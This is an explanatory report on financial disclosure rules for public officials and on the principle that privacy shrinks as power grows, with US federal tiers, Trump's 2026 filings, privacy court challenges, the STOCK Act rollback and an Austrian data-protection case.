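# Financial disclosure by public officials and the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows

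## What the principle says and how to take a disclosure rule apart

Financial disclosure is a legal duty on public officials to report what they own, earn and owe, and which positions they hold outside their job. A public official here is someone who holds a government post with real responsibility for public affairs. Outside the United States, the report is usually called an asset declaration. Governments require it mainly to reveal conflicts of interest, which are private interests that could improperly influence how someone performs a public duty, and to find wealth that a salary cannot explain. anticor.world's *Guidance on How to Develop an Effective Anti-Corruption Declaration Form Released* reports that 160 countries have some form of financial disclosure.

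Asset declaration rules are among several kinds of rules that reduce people's privacy as they gain power. Newspapers may write more freely about prominent people than about private citizens, and banks examine politicians' accounts more closely than those of ordinary customers. These rules share the scaling principle: the more power a person or entity holds, the less privacy they may claim.

A clerk who renews library cards, a transport minister and a famous singer all own shares in the same construction company. Under the principle, the clerk may keep her shares private because nothing she does at work can raise their value. The minister must report his because he awards road contracts. The singer awards no contracts, so she doesn't have to report hers either. But if her drinking spoils a concert, reporters may write about it in a way that they may not write about the clerk's. Power affects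 how much privacy a person loses, and the kind of power affects which part of their life becomes less private.

Sunil Abraham, who led the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, said that privacy protection should be inversely proportionate to power and transparency directly proportionate to it. He credits the second half to Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Anderson opens *Cypherpunk Ethics* with a blunter version, "Privacy for the Weak, Transparency for the Powerful". Power has no unit, so the proportions shouldn't be read literally, but they support a ranking in which a minister gets less privacy than a clerk.

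### Where the idea comes from

The modern right to privacy had an exception for public life from the start. Warren and Brandeis (1890), in *The Right to Privacy*, complained that instantaneous photographs and newspaper gossip were exposing domestic life, and argued that the common law, the law judges build up case by case, already held a remedy. Courts had long stopped people from publishing other people's letters and diaries. In the English case of Prince Albert v. Strange, the court forbade even a written description of etchings that Queen Victoria and her husband had made for their own pleasure. Warren and Brandeis thought such rulings made sense as protection of the person but little sense as protection of property.

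Warren and Brandeis also set limits on the right to privacy. They wrote that some people have "in varying degrees" given up the right to live out of public view, so the same fact can be private for one person and public for another. For example, they considered it an intrusion to print that a retiring individual has a speech impediment or cannot spell, but acceptable to print the same about a would-be congressman. They proposed to protect facts about a person's private life that have no legitimate connection with fitness for a public position or with anything done in a public capacity. They also held that everyone is entitled to keep some things private, "whether in public life or not".

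This is close to the scaling principle but narrower. Warren and Brandeis thought the loss of privacy followed from relevance and from a person's decision to enter public life, and that high rank alone was not enough. A candidate holds no power yet, but he loses some privacy because voters are about to decide whether to elect him. Queen Victoria had the highest rank in her society, yet her etchings stayed private.

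### Privacy, secrecy and transparency

Philosophers and lawyers share no single definition of privacy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, which traces one influential account, privacy as control over information about oneself, back to Warren and Brandeis. That account suits disclosure law well, so this report defines privacy as control over access to information about oneself. In *Right to privacy* (1998), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians, similarly added the right to control one's own data to an older resolution's description of privacy as living one's own life "with a minimum of interference".

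Under this definition, as Devine (2023) points out in *The Political Privacy Dilemma*, a person has no right to privacy over some part of life if others are entitled to look into it, even if they never do. A minister whose declaration sits unread in a public archive has therefore already lost this right over its contents. Some philosophers hold instead that privacy shrinks only when somebody looks. The control view is more useful for judging a disclosure law, because such a law grants the entitlement to look.

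Secrecy differs from privacy. Where someone worships is private but often not secret, and a state secret is not private. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, explains the difference through accountability. Private information is nobody else's legitimate concern, so nobody can claim privacy towards the people to whom they must answer. A stockbroker who loses a client's savings cannot tell the client that the trades were her private business. Mokrosinska argues that governments likewise answer to citizens and so have no right to privacy against them. They may still have a right to secrecy, but it must come from their relationship with citizens and from the authority that citizens have reason to accept.

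Officials benefit from blurring secrecy and privacy. When British ministers refused to release the minutes of the Cabinet's March 2003 discussion of war in Iraq, they said that frank argument needed a "private space". The minutes recorded an official decision, so the ministers were defending secrecy in the language of privacy. GISWatch's *Secrecy, privacy and transparency* reports that officials often invoke privacy to conceal dishonesty. Asset declarations are harder to classify, because a minister's shares are ordinarily private and concern other people only because they may influence an official act.

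Transparency is the ability of outsiders to find out what a person or institution does. *The Transparency Fix* sets out the usual reasoning: the state can punish people and wage war, and it works at a distance from them, so the public must be able to see what officials do to hold them to account. The best-known slogan for this came from an attack on bankers. Brandeis (1913), in *Other People's Money*, wrote that "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". Investment banks were taking large hidden commissions on the stocks and bonds they sold, and he wanted them to state the commission in large type in every circular and advertisement. He expected investors who saw an excessive charge to refuse to buy, so that charges would fall without any official setting them. On this account, publicity works only when it reaches someone who can act on it.

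### Office, fame and wealth

Power here means the ability to decide things for other people, or to influence what they do and think. The laws treat three sources of power differently.

Public office gives a person legal authority, and lawmakers respond by requiring that person to disclose their finances. Devine distinguishes leaders with wide discretion, such as heads of government and ministers, from ordinary members of parliament who must vote as their party instructs. He treats the leaders as his central case because they have the most power over everyone else.

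Fame gives a person attention and sometimes influence, but no authority. Fame alone does not require anyone to file a financial disclosure, though it does reduce a person's legal protection when others write about them. In a resolution that followed the death of the Princess of Wales, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe defined public figures so broadly that it nearly erased the distinction between fame and public office. Its definition covers people who hold public office, people who use public resources, and anyone with a role in public life, including the arts and sport. The Assembly accepted that such a position puts more pressure on privacy and noted that many people choose it, which is truer of a minister than of a singer's child.

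Wealth can buy control without public office or fame. Brandeis's example was the banker J. P. Morgan, who in 1910 paid $3 million for insurance company shares that could legally earn him less than an eighth of one per cent a year but gave him control of $504 million in assets. "Power breeds wealth as wealth breeds power," Brandeis wrote, but his remedy applied to the commission on each sale, not to the banker's own fortune. A rich person without a public post can still keep a great deal hidden. After the Panama Papers, a leak of files about offshore companies, some people accused the journalists of attacking privacy. GIJN's *Are Panama Papers Really a Campaign Against Privacy?* answered with Abraham's formula, treating hidden money as a form of power.

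### A principle that people mostly assume

Few people have argued for the scaling principle at length. Devine calls it the orthodox view and finds it in public opinion, court rulings and philosophy, but describes the question as "surprisingly undertheorised". In a 2006 British survey he cites, only 26% of respondents thought that members of parliament and ministers should have the right to keep their private lives private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) similarly remarks that calls for openness in general seem uncontroversial, while the reasons for it and its proper extent are much less clear.

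Abraham's case rests mostly on an example. India was issuing biometric identity numbers to its whole population, partly to stop theft from subsidy schemes. He proposed numbering politicians and bureaucrats instead, and publishing an audit trail of the money as it moved down to the villages, since the large thefts happen near the top. The example shows that scrutiny of the powerful can be worth more than scrutiny of the poor. It leaves open whether the reason is power itself or something that usually comes with it, such as the duty to account for other people's money. The answer affects, among other things, whether the principle can extend to companies or AI systems. Devine argues that exposure also does harm, because it drives able candidates away and damages the judgment of those who stay. The principle has to be tested on actual rules, which differ in more ways than it suggests.

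### Five questions for any rule

A disclosure rule can be broken down into five questions: whom does it cover, what must they disclose, who may see it, who checks it, and when does the duty end? Dominguez (2024), in *Improving and enforcing income, interest and asset declaration systems*, lists seven elements: coverage, content, frequency, verification, bodies, sanctions and public access. Verification, bodies and sanctions all belong under checking, and frequency belongs with content, because a yearly snapshot shows less than a report after every purchase. The end of the duty deserves its own heading, which her list does not include.

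Suppose a town adopts this rule: each January, every council member must send the town clerk a list of the land they own in the town, and any resident may read the lists at the town hall.

The rule covers council members but not the head of planning, an unelected official who drafts every building permit. It also leaves out spouses, so a councillor can avoid disclosing a field by putting it in her husband's name. It puts the mayor and the newest councillor in the same tier, meaning a group of posts with the same disclosure duty, whereas American federal law uses different forms for different ranks.

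Councillors must disclose their land, which is the right thing to ask about when the council decides where people may build. The list omits debts, shares in building firms and any land just outside the town. It also reveals too much in one respect, because including a councillor's own house gives away her address, which tells voters little and could help a stalker. The test is relevance, as it was for Warren and Brandeis. India once put bureaucrats' arrival and departure times on a public website, and Abraham, though enthusiastic about transparency, dismissed this as bean counting. Whom the bureaucrats met and which papers they handled mattered more.

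The audience, meaning those allowed to see what officials disclose, is any resident who walks to the town hall. That is many more people than a single ethics officer but far fewer than the internet would reach. Georgia gives the public full access to its officials' digital declarations, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Briefing note UNGASS Asset Disclosure* (2026). Brandeis would have thought that filing at the town hall was not public enough. He compared filing a statement with an official to a food law that has the maker deposit the list of ingredients with a government department instead of printing it on the label. But his investor was about to spend her own money and needed the figure at that moment. A resident needs to know about the field only when the council votes on it, and a rule could require the councillor to declare it then.

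Nobody checks the lists. The clerk who collects them has no duty to compare them with the land register and works for the people who file them. A councillor who leaves a field off the list faces no penalty under the rule. These defects are ordinary. U4, the anti-corruption centre behind Dominguez's guide, names missing verification duties and weak sanctions among the things that defeat declaration systems. Assets abroad are even harder to check. In 2021, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia signed a treaty that lets their authorities exchange such data directly, the first agreement of its kind.

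The duty to file ends when the member leaves the council. A councillor can vote for a new road in November, step down in December, buy the land beside the route in February and never have to disclose the purchase. The UNCAC Coalition asks governments to regulate the related "revolving door", the movement of people between public posts and private jobs in the same field. The rule also sets no limit on how long the old lists stay public, so people could still be reading them decades after the member leaves.

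The same questions apply to rules that don't involve a disclosure form. When a newspaper writes about the singer, the law of defamation and privacy determines whether she counts as a public figure, which facts about her the paper may publish, and whether she becomes a private person again twenty years after her last record. The audience is the general public, and a court does the checking, usually after publication.

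If the town wanted its rule to follow the scaling principle, it could tighten the mayor's duty at any of the five points, but the points differ in how much privacy he would lose and how likely a false list is to be caught. An auditor who checked his list against the land register and showed it to nobody else would take away little of his privacy, and could well catch more errors than a thousand residents who are free to read the list but never do. Putting the list online without an auditor would take away far more of his privacy, and readers couldn't tell from the list alone whether it was true.

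## How United States law grades financial disclosure by rank

The executive branch of the United States government has three tiers of financial disclosure, based on the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. Roughly one employee in a hundred files a report that the public may read, about one in seven files a report that only ethics officers see, and the rest file nothing.

### A law after Watergate

Congress passed the Act four years after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, the scandal about a 1972 burglary at the Democratic Party's offices and the White House's attempt to cover it up. Other scandals in those years involved money. Nixon's vice president, Spiro Agnew, resigned in October 1973 and pleaded no contest to tax evasion after prosecutors gathered evidence that contractors had given him cash. Nixon paid less than $1,000 in federal income tax for each of 1970 and 1971, and congressional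 staff later calculated that he owed more than $470,000.

Many federal employees were already reporting their holdings by then, under a 1965 order from President Johnson, but only in confidence to their own agencies. In 1978 Congress made senior officials' reports public and extended the duty to report to all three branches of government. The Act also created the Office of Government Ethics, a small agency that supervises the system in the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), which writes briefings for Congress, the duty covers the president, the vice president, members of Congress, candidates for those offices, federal judges up to the Supreme Court, and well-paid staff in every branch. Filers must also report much of the same information about their spouses and dependent children, so the councillor who put a field in her husband's name would not avoid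 disclosure here.

### Pay, closeness to power and control of money

Federal law decides who must file a public financial disclosure report mostly by pay. The U.S. Code requires one from anyone in an executive branch post above GS-15, the top grade on the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff. For posts on other scales, the requirement starts at 120% of the lowest GS-15 salary, and for uniformed officers it starts at the rank of brigadier general or its naval equivalent.

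Because salary is only a rough guide to power, Congress requires some officials to file publicly whatever they earn. These include aides in confidential or policymaking posts, unless the Office of Government Ethics exempts the post, and each agency's chief ethics officer. Nominees to posts that need Senate confirmation must file within five days after the president sends their names to the Senate, so they lose some financial privacy before they take up the post. All these filers use Form 278e, and they report trades in shares and bonds during the year on a shorter form, 278-T.

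Below the public tier, filing depends on control over other people's money. *Updates Are Needed to the Public Reporting Requirements* (2024), by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes confidential filers as typically lower-level employees whose duties carry a heightened risk of conflicts of interest. The regulations cover staff who take a substantial part in decisions on contracts, grants, licences, regulation or audits. A purchasing officer who chooses the supplier of army boots therefore files the confidential Form 450, while a historian on the same salary at the same base files nothing. Fewer people see Form 450 than the public form, and it requires less information, since filers name their holdings but don't report their value.

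The Office of Government Ethics' *2024 Agency Profile* (2024) counts more than 26,000 public filers and nearly 390,000 confidential filers among more than 2.7 million employees. The office's *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* gives the latest annual figures: 33,301 public and 407,912 confidential reports were due in 2025. These figures count reports, not people, and one person may file on arriving and again on leaving.

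Among officials who file public reports, rank makes little difference to what they must disclose. Of the public reports due from regular staff in 2025, 12,683 were from career executives and 682 from Senate-confirmed officials. The president completes the same form as both groups. One exception is the mortgage on a filer's own home, which most filers may leave out but the president, the vice president, members of Congress and many Senate-confirmed officials must report.

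Temporary advisers fit the tiers badly. A "special government employee" works for the government for no more than 130 days a year, sometimes without pay, but may have considerable influence. Agencies counted 33,470 of them in 2025. Of those required to file a disclosure, more than 99% filed confidentially. Advisers in the public tier filed 204 of the 248 reports due, or 82%, compared with 99% across the public tier as a whole.

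### One report from filing to sale

Suppose the president nominates the finance director of a bridge-building company as deputy secretary of transportation, and she owns $300,000 of its shares. Within five days she files a Form 278e. She lists her job at the company, her exact salary, the shares and the dividends. She reports the value of the shares only as a band, $250,001 to $500,000. The bands start at $1,001 to $15,000 and end with one for everything above $50 million.

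The department's ethics official and the Office of Government Ethics compare the list with the duties of the job. They don't audit the report, and the regulations let them take it at face value unless something is obviously missing or unclear, or they happen to know otherwise. Because the conflict here is plain, the nominee signs an ethics agreement, a letter saying how she will resolve it. She promises to resign from the company, to sell the shares, usually within 90 days of confirmation, and to recuse herself from (stay out of) decisions that affect the company until then. The Office sends her report to the Senate committee considering her nomination, and she updates her income figures before the hearing.

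An official who sells an asset to avoid a conflict of interest may owe a lot of tax, so the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets her postpone the tax on her gains if she reinvests the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds. An official with a smaller stake might keep it and rely on recusal alone, or ask her agency for a waiver.

Once in office, senior officials must file a public financial disclosure report by 15 May each year. Their agency then has 60 days to check each report for conflicts of interest, and in 2025 agencies met that deadline for 94% of public reports. Officials must also tell their ethics office within three business days if they start negotiating for a private job, and must file a final report within 30 days of leaving office.

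Anyone can ask to read a senior official's reports, ethics agreement and waivers. The Office of Government Ethics warns readers that using a report for commercial purposes, credit checks or fundraising can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,132, though news organisations may publish what they find. The office must destroy most reports six to seven years after their creation, and by then a former official's finances are largely private again.

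### The conflict law and the president's exemption

The nominee has a strong reason to sell, because a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids executive branch employees to take part officially in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse or minor child count as the employee's own. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation. In 2025, agencies granted 249 waivers to employees and 102 to members of advisory committees.

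The conflict-of-interest statute doesn't cover the president or the vice president. A deputy secretary who recuses herself can hand the matter to a colleague, but nobody else holds the president's constitutional powers. A president with shares in a defence company could hardly step aside from every decision about the armed forces. In 1974, when Nelson Rockefeller, heir to an oil fortune, was about to become vice president, the Justice Department concluded that the statute didn't apply to either office. Congress wrote the exemption into law in 1989.

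The president must still file, because the Act lists him first among the officials it covers. The deputy secretary's disclosures help enforce a rule that can force her to sell assets or stand aside. No such rule applies to the president, so any pressure on him has to come from Congress, the press or voters who have read the report. Gaps and delays in his filings therefore do more harm than the same faults in hers.

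### Congress and the Supreme Court

Members of Congress file with the Clerk of the House or the Secretary of the Senate and report trades by the same deadlines as the president. The conflict-of-interest statute covers neither them nor the president. A senator may hold bank shares while sitting on the committee that writes banking law, and House members largely decide for themselves whether a personal stake is direct enough to bar them from voting. Ethics committees made up of fellow members review the reports. Several bills would ban members from trading shares.

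Judges have a stricter rule about conflicts under a separate statute, which requires a judge who owns even one share in a company to withdraw from any case involving that company. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* compared judges' disclosure reports with their case lists and found that 131 judges had heard cases involving companies in which they or their families held shares. Congress responded in May 2022 by requiring judges to file transaction reports too.

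The rule on withdrawing from cases also binds Supreme Court justices, but each justice decides alone whether to obey it. The Court's 2023 code of conduct has no enforcement procedure. Disclosure also has gaps. The U.S. Code lets filers omit food, lodging and entertainment received as personal hospitality. In 2023 reporters revealed that Justice Clarence Thomas had for years accepted luxury trips from Harlan Crow, a Texas businessman, without reporting them. Thomas said colleagues had advised him early on that he didn't need to report hospitality from close friends.

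### The president's filings in 2026

President Trump reported his trades for January to March 2026 on the transaction version of the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026). One entry is a purchase of Nvidia shares on 10 February, in the $1,000,001 to $5,000,000 band.

The U.S. Code requires filers to report a trade within 30 days of learning of it and no later than 45 days after the trade, so the report was due by 27 March at the latest. The Deep Dive's *Ethics Filing Reveals President Bought AI Chip, Defense Stocks* (2026) found that the president signed it on 8 May, 42 days after that deadline, and that the Office received it on 12 May. The report listed 3,642 trades.

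The filer paid late fees, according to a note on the cover that gives no amount. The Washington Examiner's *Trump publicly praised companies within days of buying their stocks* gives the penalty as the standard $200, which is at most 0.02% of the price of the Nvidia purchase alone. The law charges the fee per report, not per trade, so a single fee comes to less than six cents a trade.

The form also lists an earlier Nvidia purchase, made on 6 January and worth between $500,001 and $1,000,000. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the authorities should investigate it, because a week later the administration loosened export rules so that Nvidia could sell chips to China. A report filed on the legal deadline, 20 February, would have come more than five weeks after the rule change.

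Trump told reporters that funds run his money and that he never speaks to the people who manage it. JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* (2026) notes that entries marked "unsolicited" and "discretion exercised" fit that account. The "unsolicited" mark is weak evidence, since brokers use it for any order they didn't recommend, whoever placed it. Even if outside managers chose every trade, the president can read in his own reports which companies he owns, so the conflict of interest remains. The managers' independence would, however, rule out trading on inside information.

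His annual report followed on 30 June, after a 45-day extension. Its pages are numbered to 847, though JURIST and some other news outlets counted 927. The Office of Government Ethics released the report with a reviewer's comment on the cover recording late fees for trades that had never appeared on a Form 278-T. The report also acknowledged that Trump had "inadvertently omitted" licensing deals for watches, sneakers and fragrances from the previous year's report. Stores openly sold the watches and sneakers in 2024, yet the earlier report passed review, as one would expect when reviewers take reports at face value.

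Still, Trump's annual report showed nearly $1.4 billion in revenue from cryptocurrency ventures in 2025 and 11 gifts worth more than $371,000, including a $250,000 sculpture from a business owner. It didn't show how much of the revenue he kept after expenses.

On 6 November the White House web page that lists disclosure forms for the president and his senior staff went offline without explanation. According to CBS News (2026), it came back after the network asked about it. Readers could still look in the Office of Government Ethics' own public collection or in ProPublica's *Explore Financial Disclosures From President Trump and 2,300 of His Appointees* (2026). But the people whose finances these forms are meant to expose also run some of the websites that publish them.

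### Do fixed fees and wide bands weaken the duty at the top?

The late fee is $200 for everyone, and it applies only when a report is more than 30 days late. Because the law allows 45 days to report a trade, a filer can keep one hidden for 75 days without paying a fee. The fee is a thousandth of the annual pay of a career executive earning $200,000. Trump's cryptocurrency ventures brought in $200 about every five seconds in 2025. A fee of 1% of the minimum of the reported value range would have been $10,000 for the February Nvidia purchase alone.

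Lower-ranking filers, however, often pay no late fee. In 2025 agencies collected 129 late fees on transaction reports and waived 434, although the law reserves waivers for extraordinary circumstances. Compared with those filers, Trump got no special favour. The fee is meant to prompt forgetful people, and Congress intended other penalties for deliberate offenders. Under the U.S. Code, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $50,000, a limit regulators have since raised for inflation, on anyone who knowingly and wilfully hides or falsifies information. Falsifying a report can also bring a year in prison.

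These heavier penalties depend on the Justice Department, whose leaders the president appoints. The Office of Government Ethics can certify a report but can't compel a correction, and Trump dismissed its director in February 2025. Prosecutors also seldom act against lower-ranking officials. In 2025, agencies sent 141 possible violations of the conflict and disclosure laws to the Justice Department, which accepted eight for prosecution and declined 121.

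Campaign Legal Center's *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies*, from a group that campaigns for stricter ethics rules, counts 418 public reports that officials failed to file in 2025, almost four times the earlier number. The count stops at 31 December, so some of those reports could have arrived in January. Agencies nevertheless referred nobody to the Attorney General for failing to file.

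The officials who check disclosures have also become fewer and less independent. In an August 2026 analysis, the Campaign Legal Center found 274 fewer ethics officials than before. Political appointees held 20% of the top agency ethics posts, up from 14%.

The value bands make conflicts harder to spot, but less so than the fees do. Under the regulations, an official may usually act on a matter involving a company if she owns no more than $15,000 of its publicly traded shares, and the lowest band ends at that figure. Above it, the deputy secretary must sell or stand aside whether she owns $300,000 or $3 million, so her ethics officer needs only a rough value, and reporting one preserves some of her privacy.

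The president has no such threshold, and readers of his disclosures want to know instead how much he stands to gain. The bands are too wide to show this. The top of each band is two to two and a half times the bottom between $100,000 and $1 million, but five times the bottom between $1 million and $25 million. If Nvidia's shares rose by 20%, he would gain between $200,000 and $1 million on the February purchase. His November transaction report, covering September trades, lists one fund purchase of between $5,000,001 and $25,000,000. The bands are least precise for the richest filers, which conflicts with the scaling principle. Congress could fix this simply by requiring exact values above $1 million, at least from officials whom the conflict statute exempts.

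### Why courts rejected the privacy challenges

Officials have argued that forced disclosure violates their constitutional right to privacy. Courts have accepted that officials have this right but have still ruled against them. The leading case, Nixon v. Administrator of General Services (1977), was about a president's papers rather than his finances. The former president challenged a law that gave government archivists custody of some 42 million pages of his documents and 880 tape recordings. The Supreme Court agreed that presidents keep a right to privacy in personal matters unconnected with their public acts. It upheld the law because only a small fraction of the material was private, nobody could separate that fraction without looking through everything, and the archivists had a good record of discretion.

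In Plante v. Gonzalez (1978), five Florida state senators challenged a state constitutional amendment that made elected officials publish their assets and debts. The federal appeals court took financial privacy seriously but found it outweighed by the state's interests in informing voters, deterring corruption, building public confidence and helping prosecutors catch offenders. It added that people who choose to run for office must expect less privacy than others, though they don't lose all of it.

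Federal judges then challenged the 1978 Act itself in Duplantier v. United States (1979). The argument about voters fitted them poorly because they never run for election, but the same appeals court ruled against them. The judges who decided the case, who also had to file reports under the Act, held that Congress's aims of discouraging conflicts of interest and strengthening confidence in government applied to judges too.

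In Barry v. City of New York (1983), a federal appeals court extended this reasoning well below the top ranks. The city required most employees earning $30,000 or more to file financial reports, which the public could inspect. Police officers and firefighters were among those who objected. The court upheld the law, partly because employees could ask a city board to keep particular items private, and the board would consider whether the information was relevant to their work. If a city may publish the finances of a firefighter earning $30,000, then Congress and the regulators keep the reports of 390,000 confidential filers private by choice, not because the Constitution requires it.

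## Where publication went too far: the STOCK Act and a Lithuanian case

Before 2012, anyone could read a senior American civil servant's financial disclosure report, but few people did. A reader had to apply in writing to the official's agency, give a name, occupation and address, and accept the legal limits on using the report. The Office of Government Ethics expected about 450 applications a year across the executive branch. Then Congress ordered agencies to put the reports of nearly 28,000 officials online. A year later it withdrew the order for almost all of them.

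### How a law about Congress reached the civil service

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act began as a 2006 bill by two representatives to stop fellow members of Congress from trading on information they picked up at work. It stalled until the television programme *60 Minutes* reported on lawmakers' trades in November 2011, and President Obama signed it on 4 April 2012. Insider trading law had never exempted members of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials*, so the Act's statement that they were covered mainly corrected a popular belief. The larger change was to disclosure. Officials now had to report each trade within 45 days, and the public would be able to read their reports online.

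Congress added civil servants to the bill late. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *The STOCK Act* (2013), a review that Congress commissioned, the Senate adopted an amendment in February 2012 that would have made public the trade reports of some 300,000 executive branch employees, most of whom filed only confidential reports. A week later the House limited this to the roughly 28,000 who already filed public reports. Neither chamber held hearings on the change.

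Agencies were to post the reports on their websites from 31 August 2012, and within 18 months the public would get databases that it could search, sort and download. Only downloading would require a login, and people would no longer have to apply in writing to see the reports.

Officials would still list the same holdings in the same value bands, for themselves, their spouses and their dependent children. The Act also required faster reports of trades and, for the highest posts, disclosure of home mortgages, but the civil servants who went to court objected to more people being able to read their forms.

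### The injunction

In July 2012 a group of former national security, diplomatic and law enforcement officials warned congressional leaders that online reports would be "a jackpot for enemies of the United States". They argued that foreign intelligence services look for officials in debt, who are easier to blackmail, and that criminals could identify wealthy diplomats in dangerous countries or the families of prosecutors pursuing them.

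The Senior Executives Association, which represents career executives, sued on 2 August together with associations of diplomats, government scientists and immigration judges. Judge Alexander Williams of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled for them on 13 September in *Senior Executives Association et al v. United States of America et al*, temporarily barring the government from publishing their reports.

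Williams applied a balancing test. Because the constitutional right to privacy covers financial information, the government had to show a compelling interest that outweighed the officials' interest in privacy, and the test also considered its precautions against misuse. In the nearest precedent, *Walls v. City of Petersburg* (1990), the court ruled against an employee who refused to list her debts for her employer, but only four people could open the filing cabinet that held such records, and the city locked it at night. Williams called publication "a bell that one cannot unring" and compared the 450 applications expected each year with the 28,000 officials whose reports anyone could now open without giving a name.

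The ruling was provisional, and the government had not answered the officials' main arguments. Williams accepted that fighting corruption was a compelling interest and thought it at least plausible that Congress could demand more of its own members than of civil servants. The Congressional Research Service noted that courts elsewhere had not necessarily recognised so broad a right to privacy. But the appeals courts rejected officials' challenges in *Plante*, *Duplantier* and *Barry* between 1978 and 1983, when people had to go and ask for a paper copy of a public report.

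### Why a database differs from a filing cabinet

The Supreme Court had already recognised that people have a privacy interest in public records about them being hard to find. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Court ruled against the journalists, even though arrests and convictions are usually on public record in a courthouse or police station. It reasoned that finding those records one by one takes a diligent search, while a computerised summary puts them all in one place. The Court called the protection that comes from records being hard to find "practical obscurity".

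The executives' reports were less scattered than Medico's record, since each agency held a complete form for each filer, but the effort of requesting them kept them obscure. A reporter who wants to know which officials at a drug regulator own shares in one manufacturer must request every official's paper report and read them all. A searchable database gives her the list in seconds, and it does the same for a thief who wants a list of officials with large bank deposits.

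Devine holds that people lose privacy once others are entitled to look, whether or not anyone does. This view can explain what officials lost when these reports went online, although practical obscurity is awkward for it because the public was already entitled to read them before 2012. Readers then had to identify themselves, and some agencies told officials which people had asked for their reports. Dropping these conditions widened the entitlement, so officials lost some control before anyone opened the page.

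### The security review and the cutback

Congress postponed the online posting three times between August and December 2012. The second of these laws, in September, also ordered the review by the National Academy of Public Administration. A five-member panel led the review, and its staff interviewed more than 150 people from 59 organisations. In March 2013 the panel recommended suspending the online posting plan indefinitely.

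It found that outside readers would add little, because spotting a conflict of interest requires knowing what the official's job involves. An ethics officer knows whether an executive who owns shares in an aircraft maker also handles its contracts, but a stranger reading her form does not. Insider trading cases usually start with a tip to an agency's inspector general, who can already read the form. It also found that publication carried risks. The Defense Department estimated that 30% of its public filers worked in intelligence posts, and the State Department feared that foreign criminals and spies would use the reports to find staff who were rich or in financial trouble. Nearly every agency told of executives who were thinking of retiring or taking a lower grade to keep their finances off the internet.

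The panel admitted that it had little evidence of actual harm. House members' annual reports had been online since 2008 and those of many political appointees since 2009, but nobody collected data on whether this had hurt anyone, and victims of identity theft can seldom tell where the thief got their information. The panel's conclusion therefore rested on expert opinion, some of it from groups that represented the officials whose reports were in question.

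According to the Congressional Record's *Modifying the Requirements Under the STOCK Act* (2013), the Senate took up the bill by unanimous consent on 11 April, the day it was introduced. The House passed it the next day, and Obama signed it on 15 April, when posting was due to begin. The new law, *Online Access of Financial Disclosure Statements and Forms* (Public Law 113-7, 2013), kept online posting compulsory for the president, the vice president, members of Congress, candidates for Congress, and Senate-confirmed officials on the two highest executive pay levels, such as cabinet secretaries and their deputies. For everyone else among the nearly 30,000 filers in the executive branch and Congress, reports went back to being disclosed on request. They still had to file the same reports by the same deadlines.

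The panel had opposed a searchable public database for any filer, even the president. Congress partly agreed in 2013. It kept public access through databases on official websites but dropped the requirement that people be able to search, sort and download the data. The Congressional Research Service read the new wording as still requiring a search function.

Before 2012 the law treated everyone who filed a public report much alike, but after 2013 how easily people could see a report depended on the filer's rank. If the deputy secretary of transportation sold shares in a bridge-building company, her report would be online. The career executive who runs the department's bridge programme might have more influence over any single contract, but a reader would have to request his report.

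Congress gave the officials most of what they wanted, so their lawyers withdrew the case on 17 April 2013, along with a parallel suit for congressional staff, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Senior Executives Association v. United States*. No appeals court decided whether the original plan was constitutional.

### What critics said was lost

The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, attacked the panel's reasoning in *The STOCK Act and Security through Obscurity* (2013), published twelve days before Obama signed the cutback. It argued that having to write a letter would not stop a blackmailer who stood to make a fortune from a report, but might stop a reporter, who would earn far less from a news story. Making access harder would therefore drive away useful readers before dangerous ones. The foundation said that if the forms contained details that were unsafe to publish,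 Congress should remove those details for everyone.

The argument is convincing in the case of a determined spy, who can apply under a false name because the law gives agencies no way to check an applicant's identity. It is weaker for a fraudster working through thousands of records, who needs to get each one with almost no effort. Obscurity protects people against mass and casual misuse, and those are the dangers a searchable database would have increased most.

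The foundation would have exempted staff in sensitive jobs and posted all the other reports, arguing that "public means online". This approach fits the panel's evidence better than a division by rank. The dangers the panel described fell mainly on people in intelligence, law enforcement and posts abroad, and an executive who manages farm subsidies in Washington faces few of them. Congress could also have copied the courts, which since 1998 have been able to black out parts of a judge's report after consulting the U.S. Marshals Service, the agency that protects judges.

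The main loss was the ability to compare many reports at once. The *Wall Street Journal* relied on such a comparison in 2021 to expose judges' conflicts of interest. Someone who wanted to do the same for senior regulators would have to gather most of their reports agency by agency.

### How European courts judged publication

European judges use a proportionality test to decide whether an intrusion on privacy serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim, and does no more harm than good. In disputes over officials' finances, they have mostly argued about necessity, that is, whether disclosing fewer details or disclosing them to fewer people would achieve the same aim.

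Austrian law required public bodies to tell the national audit office which employees earned above a set threshold, and the names and amounts went into a public report. Some bodies refused to hand over names, and two employees of the public broadcaster, Österreichischer Rundfunk, went to court. In *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law allowed such a report only if publishing the names was necessary for keeping public spending in check. It told the Austrian courts to consider whether giving the names to the auditors alone would work equally well. Austria's Constitutional Court then ruled out publishing them.

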